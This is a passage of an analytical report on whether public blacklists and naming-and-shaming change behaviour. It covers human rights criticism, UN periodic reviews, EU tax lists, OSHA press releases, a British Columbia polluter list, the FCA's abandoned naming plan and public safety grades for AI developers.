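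The motive is harder to judge in the State Department's 2025 trafficking report, which lowered Brazil and South Africa to the watch list while President Trump was quarrelling with both governments. According to BusinessDay, the report cited fewer prosecutions in both countries but credited South Africa with more convictions. A senior official told Congress that the office that writes the report had lost 71 per cent of its staff that year, according to The Spokesman-Review. To tell whether the downgrades were punishments, researchers would need to compare the two countries with others that had similar records but better relations with Washington. The same test could apply to companies, including the AI developer Anthropic after its designation by the Pentagon.

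### When condemnation makes conduct worse

Even a deserved listing may do harm. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) studied what happened after public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted how many of three sources had criticised each government in a given year: Amnesty International, the news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then measured political terror (including killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and political rights (such as fair elections) in the following year, controlling for earlier abuses, wealth, population, democracy and war.

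Hafner-Burton's main conclusion is that criticised governments often improved political rights but continued to use terror, and sometimes used more of it. The estimates behind this conclusion are uneven. When she combined the three sources of criticism, neither the rise in overall terror nor the fall in political-rights abuses was distinguishable from zero after one year. The evidence is stronger for particular abuses. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise in torture of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a government criticised by all three would score about 0.14 higher than one criticised by none. Disappearances also rose. Three years after the criticism, abuses of political rights had fallen by a small but statistically significant amount.

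Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to hold an election or pass a law but unable to control its police or militias. Or it may make a visible concession and use violence to cancel it out. Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha, whom much of the world condemned in the 1990s, held local elections while his forces terrorised voters to keep them away from the polls. The first explanation seems to fit Olusegun Obasanjo, the elected president who took office in 1999. He reformed the political system, but fighting between ethnic groups killed almost 1,000 people within a few months of the transition.

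None of this proves that criticism caused the violence. Campaigners may speak out when they see repression coming, and the terror scores came from State Department reports, which may record more abuses once a country has attracted attention. Without criticism, a government might also have killed more people. But campaigners did not simply choose the worst offenders. Only three of the 11 countries with the worst terror scores in 2000 were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included Britain and the United States.

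Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, deals with the selection problem by using a lottery. Under the UN's Universal Periodic Review, every member state takes questions and recommendations from other governments in a session of three and a half hours. In 2007 the UN drew lots for most of the order, so a country's review date should have nothing to do with whether its conduct was getting worse. Schmidt compared countries under review with the rest from 2008 to 2020. The figures are the percentage of countries that took each step in a given year:

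| Step | Not under review | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for opposition figures | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| New trials of officials for abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| New truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Schmidt argues that governments under review take steps that make them look good and avoid those that might expose more abuses. Truth commissions investigate past crimes, so a government expecting questions has a reason to delay one. Only one country created a truth commission in a year when it was under review, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate. The results for trials and truth commissions are less secure than the result for amnesties, because they weaken in a stricter test that holds fixed the review dates of 56 states. Those dates depended partly on the states' terms on the UN Human Rights Council.

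The UN's reviews did not measurably increase or reduce torture or political killings. This is good evidence against a general backlash to international scrutiny, but weaker evidence about blacklists, because the UN reviews every country in turn and no government has to explain to voters why its country was singled out.

### Shaming by friends and rivals

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the response to criticism depends on who makes it. In an interview with UChicago News, she says governments criticise their friends only when they care strongly about the issue, because criticism could damage a valuable relationship. They condemn rivals whether or not they care about the issue, since hurting a rival's reputation is useful in itself. The rival knows this and can dismiss the charge as hostile propaganda. It also has little to lose by refusing to change, because it was already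 getting little from the critic. As a result, the states that governments condemn most often are the least likely to change their behaviour in response.

*The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler, 2026) describes how Terman tested this on the UN's periodic reviews, which record who criticised whom and whether the target accepted each recommendation. Schmidt counts nearly 58,000 recommendations in the first two rounds, an average of 150 per review. Terman found that governments went easier on their strategic partners and were more willing to accept criticism from partners than from rivals.

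Partners also make milder requests, which are easier to accept. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study by Terman and Erik Voeten found the same preference when partners and other states made much the same recommendation. A bigger weakness is that a government can accept a partner's recommendation in Geneva without changing anything at home, so these data are better evidence about diplomacy than about abuses.

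Terman explains backlash through domestic politics. Many people resent foreign criticism of their country, even if they privately agree with it, so a leader can gain support by defying the critics and may look weak by giving in. In a review of Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Aloisi (2024) recounts how Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed a harsh law against homosexuality in a very public ceremony in 2014 and presented it as a defence of national independence. However, Schmidt notes that survey experiments by other researchers found evidence inconsistent with backlash.

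Governments can also make concessions while publicly defying their critics. Iranian courts sentenced Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning for adultery. Aloisi describes how Iran rejected Western criticism of the sentence and accused its critics of propaganda. But Iran never carried out the sentence, and released her in 2014. A similar campaign for Amina Lawal in Nigeria spread false information about her case and led to retaliation against local activists, who asked foreigners to stop. An appeal court overturned Lawal's sentence in 2003. The campaigns may not have saved either woman, but officials' anger alone does not show that they failed.

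If Terman is right, a listing body should consider who delivers its verdict. Conley Tyler cites South Africa, which agreed to sponsor a UN resolution against another African country because its sponsorship would carry more weight than a European country's. She also suggests that Australia create an independent body to assess friends and adversaries alike, which would spare ministers from criticising allies themselves.

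### Whether bias destroys the effect

Bias makes a list less legitimate but doesn't necessarily reduce its leverage, meaning the loss a listed party expects or the benefit it hopes to regain.

A simple calculation shows when bias matters. A listed government gains from reform if

(chance of removal with reform − chance of removal without it) × cost of staying listed > cost of reform.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reform costs $30 million:

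| | Fair list | Biased list | Biased list, heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying listed | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Chance of removal without reform | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of removal with reform | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Expected gain from reform | $80 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Reform worthwhile? | Yes | No | Yes |

On the biased list, a well-connected government has a fair chance of removal without reforming, while an unpopular one may reform and stay listed. Reform therefore has less effect on whether a government stays listed, and only a heavier penalty makes it worthwhile again. Exempting one country doesn't change another's incentive to reform. The EU's leniency towards the United States gives Panama a grievance, but Panama can still improve its own position by meeting the criteria. In October 2026 the EU moved Panama from the blacklist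 to the grey list for making progress on its commitments.

The three kinds of politicised listing should therefore have different effects. Leaving out powerful offenders gives up the list's influence over them but need not weaken its influence over others. Removing offenders under pressure does more damage, because listed parties learn that lobbying may be easier than reform. Listing a party to punish it in an unrelated dispute is the most self-defeating if the party believes that nothing it does will get it removed, or that it must give way in that dispute to be removed.

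The record broadly fits this. Liechtenstein yielded faster to a list backed by sanctions than to one without them, and countries graded by the United States on trafficking passed laws against it even though critics had long called the grades political. Pakistan complained about FATF's motives for four years while completing its plans. In Greens/EFA's *EU finance ministers agree on whitewashed blacklist*, the German politician Sven Giegold called the EU's first tax list "politically biased" but credited it with starting tax reviews in more than 40 jurisdictions. The UN Human Rights Council is also notoriously political, yet Schmidt found that its reviews changed what governments did. These cases show that a biased list can still have an effect, but we can't tell from them how much more a fair one would have achieved.

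Pressure from a blacklist can also change the behaviour of parties that have done little wrong. Fowler argues in *Geopolitics trumps EU tax haven blacklist* that Namibia suffered significantly from being listed, although it had none of the features of a tax haven. Reforms made under that kind of pressure would be a poor measure of whether a blacklist works.

Bias is most dangerous to a list that relies on persuasion, as the OECD's early one did. Neha Misra of the Solidarity Center, a labour rights group, said of the trafficking report that a low grade used to be embarrassing, but that this pressure disappears if the grades mean nothing. A new listing body without sanctions or market enforcement behind it would depend on persuasion from the start. If it spared its own funders or members, as the EU did, it would undermine its only way to make listed parties comply.

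## What happens when regulators name companies in public

A list that carries no sanctions may work better on companies than on governments, because the people who deal with a company can act on bad news about it. Customers can buy from a rival, investors can sell their shares, and workers can quit or ask for more pay. Citizens of a grey-listed country have few such choices. A president can also win votes by defying foreign critics, while a factory manager wins no obvious support by defying a safety inspector. But the pressure on a company depends on whether its customers, investors and workers care about the conduct that the regulator exposes.

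### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 American states. Together with its state counterparts, it inspected less than 1 per cent of the country's eight million regulated workplaces in 2016, so it needs each inspection to influence employers it doesn't visit. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. About 1 per cent of inspections led to penalties that large. David Michaels, who then ran OSHA, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

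The south-eastern office already used the $40,000 cut-off. In one of its cases, on 16 April 2009, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. The agency listed faults such as missing guardrails in its press release and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off in a regression discontinuity design to measure general deterrence. According to his 2017 draft of the study, he compared violations at the neighbours of workplaces penalised just above the cut-off with violations at the neighbours of those penalised just below it, counting what inspectors found over the next three years. He defined neighbours as workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, because OSHA sent its releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. Regional offices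 did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, and Johnson's analysis allows for this.

A press release about one workplace led to 1.7 fewer violations at each inspected workplace nearby, a fall of 73 per cent. Nearby workplaces also had fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents. This second result matters because an employer could reduce violations by tidying its paperwork, but could not easily hide a death. Few studies of country blacklists have measured harm this directly.

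Other research had found that an ordinary OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by up to 48 per cent. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), neighbours therefore improved about one and a half times as much as if OSHA had inspected them. The effect weakened with distance. Johnson (2022) reported that workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved, on average, three-quarters as much as they would have after an inspection.

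Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 draft gave a cautious minimum of 40, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions, presumably including how large an area to count. The 73 per cent figure is closer to what he measured. Even an effect equal to 40 inspections would be remarkable for a page of text, although OSHA still had to inspect the first workplace before it could publish anything.

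The study's design is unusually strong. OSHA told only its own staff about the cut-off, so employers had no reason to bargain a penalty down to $39,000, and penalties do not cluster just below the line. Workplaces on either side looked similar before the penalty. Johnson measured violations using inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, because publicity might change how often workers complain and therefore which workplaces get inspected. Keeping the cut-off secret prevented the kind of gaming that FATF's published thresholds encourage. A regulator that announced its cut-off could expect more employers to contest penalties slightly above it.

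### Why the neighbours improved

Johnson argues that employers feared their workers' response. Workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby may ask about their own, and employers have more reason to listen if those workers can bargain. He measured bargaining power by the county's rate of union membership and by whether the state had a right-to-work law, which weakens unions by barring compulsory fees. On both measures, workplaces in areas with strong unions improved substantially after a press release, including those without a union, while workplaces in areas with weak unions did not improve.

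Managers might instead have read the story and concluded that OSHA was getting tougher. That conclusion should have changed their behaviour in areas with weak unions too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be part of the explanation, because a worker's complaint can trigger an inspection and unions probably make complaints more likely. Areas with strong unions also differ from others in ways that a cut-off does not control for. For example, Johnson found larger effects where local newspapers were healthy, and those places may also have had strong unions. The evidence that publicity made workplaces safer is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it did.

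### A blacklist of polluters

OSHA's press releases named one workplace at a time, but the environment ministry of the Canadian province of British Columbia published a blacklist. Starting in July 1990, it listed, normally twice a year, factories and municipalities that had seriously broken the terms of their pollution permits. Each entry gave the offender's name and location, the reason for listing, and how often it had appeared before.

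The ministry went on prosecuting polluters, so *Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999) could compare the effects of publication and punishment. The study followed 15 pulp and paper mills from 1987 to 1996 and measured their discharges of suspended solids and of organic waste, which uses up oxygen in the water as it decays. Its models controlled for production, location, manufacturing process and the previous year's pollution. They also accounted for the much stricter discharge standards that the province introduced in December 1990 and phased in by 1994.

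| | Organic waste, kg per day | Suspended solids, kg per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average discharge | 10,479 | 8,687 |
| Effect of one appearance on the list | −1,111 to −1,164 | −1,225 to −1,261 |
| Effect of the stricter standards | −3,800 to −4,511 | −1,291 to −1,909 |

One appearance on the list was associated with a fall in discharge of 11 to 15 per cent of the average. The new standards cut organic waste by more than three times as much. They required mills to install a second stage of wastewater treatment, which few had before, and embarrassment alone seems unlikely to have prompted such a large investment.

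Foulon and colleagues conclude that the list probably had a stronger effect than fines, but their comparison understates the effect of an actual fine. They calculate that one appearance on the list reduced a mill's organic waste by 6.3 per cent of its permitted discharge, whereas doubling the average fine would reduce it by only 1.3 per cent. Their average fine is C$4,314 because it counts every year in which a mill paid nothing as a zero. Mills received only 17 fines, which averaged about C$34,000. At the paper's estimated rate, a fine of that size would cut organic waste by about 10 per cent of the permitted discharge, more than a listing would.

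The list did, however, reduce suspended solids, on which fines had no measurable beneficial effect. It was probably also much cheaper to run, since the province had to bring 126 prosecutions to obtain those 17 fines. The list seems to have done more than a system that rarely fined anyone. A weak regulator could therefore find a list useful, but these results don't justify giving up fines where the regulator is strong.

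The study is also small, and all but one of its mills appeared on the list at some point. Mills join the list after a bad spell, and they often recover from bad spells without any publicity. Controlling for the previous year's pollution removes only part of this problem. The study could also understate the list's effect, if unlisted mills cleaned up to stay off it.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

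Pulp mills mostly harm people who don't buy pulp, such as those who fish downstream. Studies of share prices suggest that financial markets are poor at punishing this kind of harm.

Researchers usually estimate the reputational penalty by taking the fall in share price from an event study, converting it into money, and subtracting the fine and other legal costs. If a company worth £10 billion loses £260 million of its value and has to pay £26 million in fines and legal costs, the reputational penalty is £234 million, or nine times the payment.

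*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined American companies that broke environmental law. It covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary by the investment company Mirova. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the press first reported an allegation. The losses were about the size of the legal penalties, and companies that went on to pay larger fines or damages had lost more, which suggests that shareholders expected the legal penalties and valued the shares accordingly. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but they could not distinguish that share from zero.

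The same economists had earlier found that damage to reputation accounted for more than 90 per cent of what companies lost after committing fraud. Unlike most victims of pollution, most victims of fraud trade with the company.

One weakness of the American estimates is that news of a violation often emerges over several years. An investor who hears of an investigation must guess the eventual fine, and the researcher must then estimate that guess. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, normally said nothing until it had finished a case, and then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Private lawsuits by shareholders were also very rare. The researchers started with 341 cases and were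 left with 40 after removing those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, those where news had leaked, and those where other events might have moved the share price.

Over the three days around the announcement, shares fell by an average of 1.68 per cent more than the market would explain. Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine. But the average conceals a sharp division:

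| Who was harmed | Typical misconduct | Cases | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | Selling unsuitable products, misleading advertisements, late announcements to shareholders | 26 | −2.62% |
| Outsiders | Weak money-laundering controls, market manipulation, failure to report trades | 14 | +0.24%, not distinguishable from zero |

The second figure comes from only 14 cases, so the true average could be a fall of around 2 per cent. But the difference between the groups is statistically significant and matches the American results on fraud and pollution. The second group includes cases of weak money-laundering controls, so shareholders hardly reacted even to news that their bank had failed to screen out criminals.

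The explanation is that people use a company's reputation to predict how it will treat them. A customer who learns that an insurer has cheated other customers has reason to expect the same, and will leave or demand a lower price. Investors foresee the lost business and sell their shares. But if a bank has let a launderer move money through an account, an honest depositor's account is as safe and pays as much interest as before. The depositor may disapprove, but has no reason to expect worse treatment and so no selfish reason to move. Apart from the fine, the bank's future profits barely change.

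Regulators therefore need heavier penalties for harm to outsiders, as Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU column. If a company that cheats its customers loses a further nine times its fine in market value, a £10 million fine costs it £100 million. If the victims are outsiders and the company loses nothing beyond the fine, a regulator would have to fine it £100 million to impose the same cost. This limit would also apply to AI developers if their systems mainly harmed people who had never used them.

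### How firm the limit is

One possible exception is the 2010 BP oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. Johnson cites research showing that BP's margins and sales fell significantly in the following weeks, although its petrol was no worse than before. Customers can evidently punish a company for harming strangers when the harm is spectacular and switching to a rival is easy. A pulp mill that exceeds its permit for three days gets much less attention, and its customers are other businesses.

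Public attitudes may also have changed since 2000, when the American data end. Social media has made it easier to organise a boycott, and more investors now say they care about the environment. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) tested this by repeating the pollution study with newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still indistinguishable from zero.

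However, share prices measure what shareholders lose, and managers may care about other things. An executive may dislike explaining a listing to neighbours, or worry that good engineers will refuse to join. These concerns could change a company's conduct without moving its share price. The British Columbia mills cut their pollution after being listed, even though the pollution mostly harmed outsiders.

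Foulon and colleagues suggest that local residents, lenders and suppliers can all put pressure on a polluter. A listing could also have worked as a legal warning. In 1990 the province raised the maximum fine for pollution from C$50,000 to C$3 million, so a listed mill had new reason to fear a large fine. The study cannot separate these explanations. If mills responded mainly to the legal warning, the list worked because of the law behind it, much as the EU's high-risk register strengthens FATF's warnings.

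OSHA's press releases fit the distinction between trading partners and outsiders more neatly. Workers sell their labour to the company and are the people its hazards injure, so news of a dangerous plant concerns their own safety. The releases worked where workers had the power to respond. This result is encouraging for lists that expose harm to employees or customers, but lists that expose harm to other people won't necessarily have the same effect.

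### Naming companies before anyone has proved the case

OSHA and British Columbia mostly published findings that inspectors or monitoring data had already established. A regulator that names companies still under investigation can warn people sooner, but it will also damage some that have done nothing wrong.

British Columbia had a mild version of this problem. Its list originally had a second section for operations "of concern", some of which were complying with their permits. One landfill was listed because its rubbish was attracting grizzly bears. Companies objected that they had obeyed the rules and that regional offices applied the criteria inconsistently, and the ministry dropped the section in 1994. Foulon and colleagues found that being listed in that section had no consistent effect on pollution, so the province lost little by removing it.

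The argument was much fiercer in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has regulated financial firms' conduct since 2013, normally names a firm under investigation only in "exceptional circumstances". In February 2024 it proposed to name firms whenever this served the public interest. Its revised proposal, *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024), argued that customers could protect themselves sooner, witnesses might come forward, and other firms could correct similar faults.

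Critics replied that most of the named firms might never face a penalty. Historically, 65 per cent of the FCA's cases had ended with no further action, and investigations that closed in 2023/24 had taken an average of 42 months. A firm could therefore spend more than three years under public suspicion before the regulator dropped the case. A dropped case does not prove innocence, but the firm would have had no finding to appeal against.

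The FCA answered that it now opened fewer cases and chose them better. None of the investigations it had opened into regulated firms since April 2023 had closed without action by March 2025. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were few such cases and the difficult ones were probably still open.

The two sides also disagreed about how much naming harms companies. Critics cited three companies whose shares, or whose parent's shares, fell by 5 to 14 per cent after news of an FCA investigation. One was the insurer Countrywide Assured, in 2016. The FCA replied that it had named four other firms on the same day as Countrywide, and that shares in three of the groups they belonged to rose while shares in the fourth fell by less than 1 per cent. The FCA later closed all five cases without action.

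These are one-day price changes with no adjustment for the wider market, so they are weak evidence. The four groups that escaped were also large, including Lloyds and Deutsche Bank. Armour and colleagues found that larger firms suffer smaller reputational losses, and one subsidiary's troubles are unlikely to move a big bank's share price. The risk to a small firm with one line of business could be much greater. It is probably greatest when the suspected misconduct affects customers, which is also when an early warning would be most useful to them.

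In November 2024 the FCA offered to consider the likely damage to a firm before naming it, and to give the firm ten business days to object instead of the one day's notice originally planned. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, still said in *Our response to FCA CP24/2* that the plan was disproportionate and would make Britain less attractive to business. A House of Lords committee concluded in February 2025 that the FCA had not made a convincing case, and its chairman called the consultation "an abject failure", according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). Even by the committee's lower figure, 56 per cent of cases ended without action, so naming could unfairly damage about half of the firms investigated.

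On 11 March 2025 the FCA abandoned the public-interest test, citing a lack of consensus in a letter to Parliament. Consumer and whistleblowing groups had generally supported more openness, but the industry remained largely opposed (FCA, 2025). The plan would have affected few firms. When the FCA applied its proposed test to 13 investigations that were still secret, it found only four in which it might have named the firm. Industry opposition can make it hard for a regulator to shame the companies it oversees, even when it has the legal power to do so.

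The FCA kept the less disputed parts of the plan. It can confirm an investigation that others have already made public, name unregulated firms suspected of breaking the law, and describe cases without identifying anyone. It can still name a regulated firm in exceptional circumstances. The High Court upheld one such decision, and the FCA named the firm, The Claims Protection Agency, in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond*.

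The FCA opened 33 enforcement operations between June 2025 and April 2026 and announced seven of them, five with names and two without, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA letter to Financial Services Regulation Committee on lessons learned* (2026). The two anonymous announcements concern home and travel insurance, and the FCA says it might have named the firms under the test it abandoned. Other insurers can use an anonymous notice to check their own practices. Policyholders cannot tell whether their own insurer is under investigation, so they cannot use the notice to protect themselves, and it puts little market pressure on the firms.

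## Public safety grades for AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023, researchers and campaigners have published grades for AI companies. A bad grade carries no fine or legal restriction, so the grades are a natural test of whether publicity alone changes how these companies behave. Two sets of grades have run long enough to compare editions. The AI Safety Index covers how companies manage danger, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what they disclose about their main models. Unlike on a blacklist, a company can do well on either index, but a failing grade is as public as a blacklisting.

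### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the AI Safety Index four times since December 2024. The institute hopes that making companies' practices visible and comparable will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

The institute's staff choose a set of indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and group them into six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Another, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Staff collect public documents, test results and news reports on each indicator, and survey companies about matters they rarely disclose.

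A panel of six to eight outside experts, mostly academics, then gives each company a letter grade in each domain. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them within each domain and then across the six domains. A company needs an overall average of 2.3 for a C+ and 2.0 for a C.

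| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
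| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The numerical scale stayed the same throughout, but much else changed:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
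| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Best grade for existential safety | D+ | D | D | D+ |

### How much of the rise came from the method

Six companies appear in all four editions. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and 1.74, then fell to 1.63. Most of the rise came between the first two editions, when the institute changed its method most.

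Much of the rise in overall scores came from one domain. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the domain on transparency covered lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and what company leaders said about catastrophic risks. Companies that ignored the survey also lost one grade step there. By the July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), staff had moved lobbying to another domain and added questions such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Google DeepMind's grade in this domain rose from D to B, which by itself would add at least 0.28 points to its overall score. Its overall score rose by only 0.21, so its average in the other five domains must have fallen. The same domain accounts for at least 0.33 of Anthropic's 0.51-point gain.

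The Chinese companies' grades are also hard to compare over time. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in July 2025 that its method favoured Western habits of self-regulation and public disclosure. For the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65. The companies may have improved, or the reviewers may have understood them better. Both scores fell in July 2026, although reviewers still had the summary.

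The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, seven scored lower in the second. The drops at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were tiny, and OpenAI went from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. A change of reviewers could easily cause drops that small. Replacing one of four reviewers in a domain with someone a full grade harsher would lower the domain score by 0.25, even if the company had changed nothing. The new indicators may also have lowered some scores.

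### Survey answers and Meta's rise

More companies answer the institute's questions now than in 2024, when only xAI and Zhipu did so properly. That year Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI has answered every survey since, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in December 2025, and Meta began in July 2026. But xAI stopped answering in 2026, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have never answered.

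Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation showed the companies cared (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Staff may well discuss their grades. But the survey is now less than half its original length, and taking part counts towards the grade, so companies can improve their grades with little effort by answering. Tegmark also blamed the poor grades on a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025), which suggests that he doesn't expect publicity to be enough.

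The survey does at least produce information that companies would not otherwise publish. When asked in 2024 whether it had an internal audit team, xAI replied only that someone called Dan looked around and went to "various random meetings to see what's happening". It also said it had no safety team yet but was starting interviews. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that there was still no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

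Meta rose from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026. It had expanded its safety framework and begun to run more tests, but it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. A company's rank can therefore improve because its rivals do worse.

### Existential safety and the pledges to pause

Grades for existential safety have barely changed. No company has received more than a D+ in any edition, and every company outside the top three has received an F every time. Reviewers credited the leaders with useful research but judged that none had a credible plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build. Publicity has not been enough to produce a plan the reviewers accept, though we can't tell whether the companies' plans would have been even weaker without it.

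In one important respect, companies went backwards. All six companies in the first edition had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, including conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risks. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own:

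- Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.
- Google DeepMind, in one reviewer's judgement, effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier framework.
- Meta also retreated from its commitment.

The companies can argue that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreeing to stop together under terms they can verify, and none will pause if each waits for the others.

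The grades hardly reflected this retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers also rewarded other things, such as the detail of Anthropic's framework and its commitment to outside audits. When one grade covers so many practices, a company can drop its most demanding promise and still raise its grade by writing a more detailed framework.

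### Objections to the graders

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so customers can run and alter the models themselves. It argued that customers can then build the safety controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

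The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But people who want to misuse a model can also remove its safeguards, so the indicator measures a real danger. Openness also doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a company that publishes its weights can still publish a policy to protect whistleblowers.

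Axios raised a different concern, noting that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. This matters most for existential safety, where the grade depends heavily on how dangerous a reviewer expects future AI to be, and less for simple facts, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. A company can still dismiss a bad grade as a campaigner's opinion, much as governments dismiss criticism from rivals.

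Agreement between different ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if the graders worked separately, because they use each other's work. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied the institute's indicators for that domain. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and used the Foundation Model Transparency Index as an indicator in its first edition.

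### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which relies less on judgement. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used in training. Two researchers score every answer separately, and each yes is worth a point.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
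|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Researchers' search of public documents | Reports from all 14 | Reports from 7, researchers' search for 6 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

About two-thirds of the first rise came from a change in how the researchers gathered information, which makes it weaker evidence that public grading works. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, gave them provisional scores and let them disclose more before the scores became final. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that new disclosures during this process added 14.2 points to the average. Without them, the average would have been about 44. The remaining seven points may partly reflect a different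 mix of companies, or documents that the researchers had missed the first time.

These disclosures are nevertheless the best evidence that either index changed what companies did. Each company newly disclosed information on an average of 16.6 questions. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card, a summary of a model's abilities, limits and testing. The companies might have released some of this anyway, but much of it appeared in reports they wrote for the index.

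Some of the new information was easy for companies to give. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose partly because several companies said they used no outside workers. The researchers also gave points to companies for stating that they would not share a particular fact. OpenAI gained only one point, for clarifying its position on detecting text written by its model.

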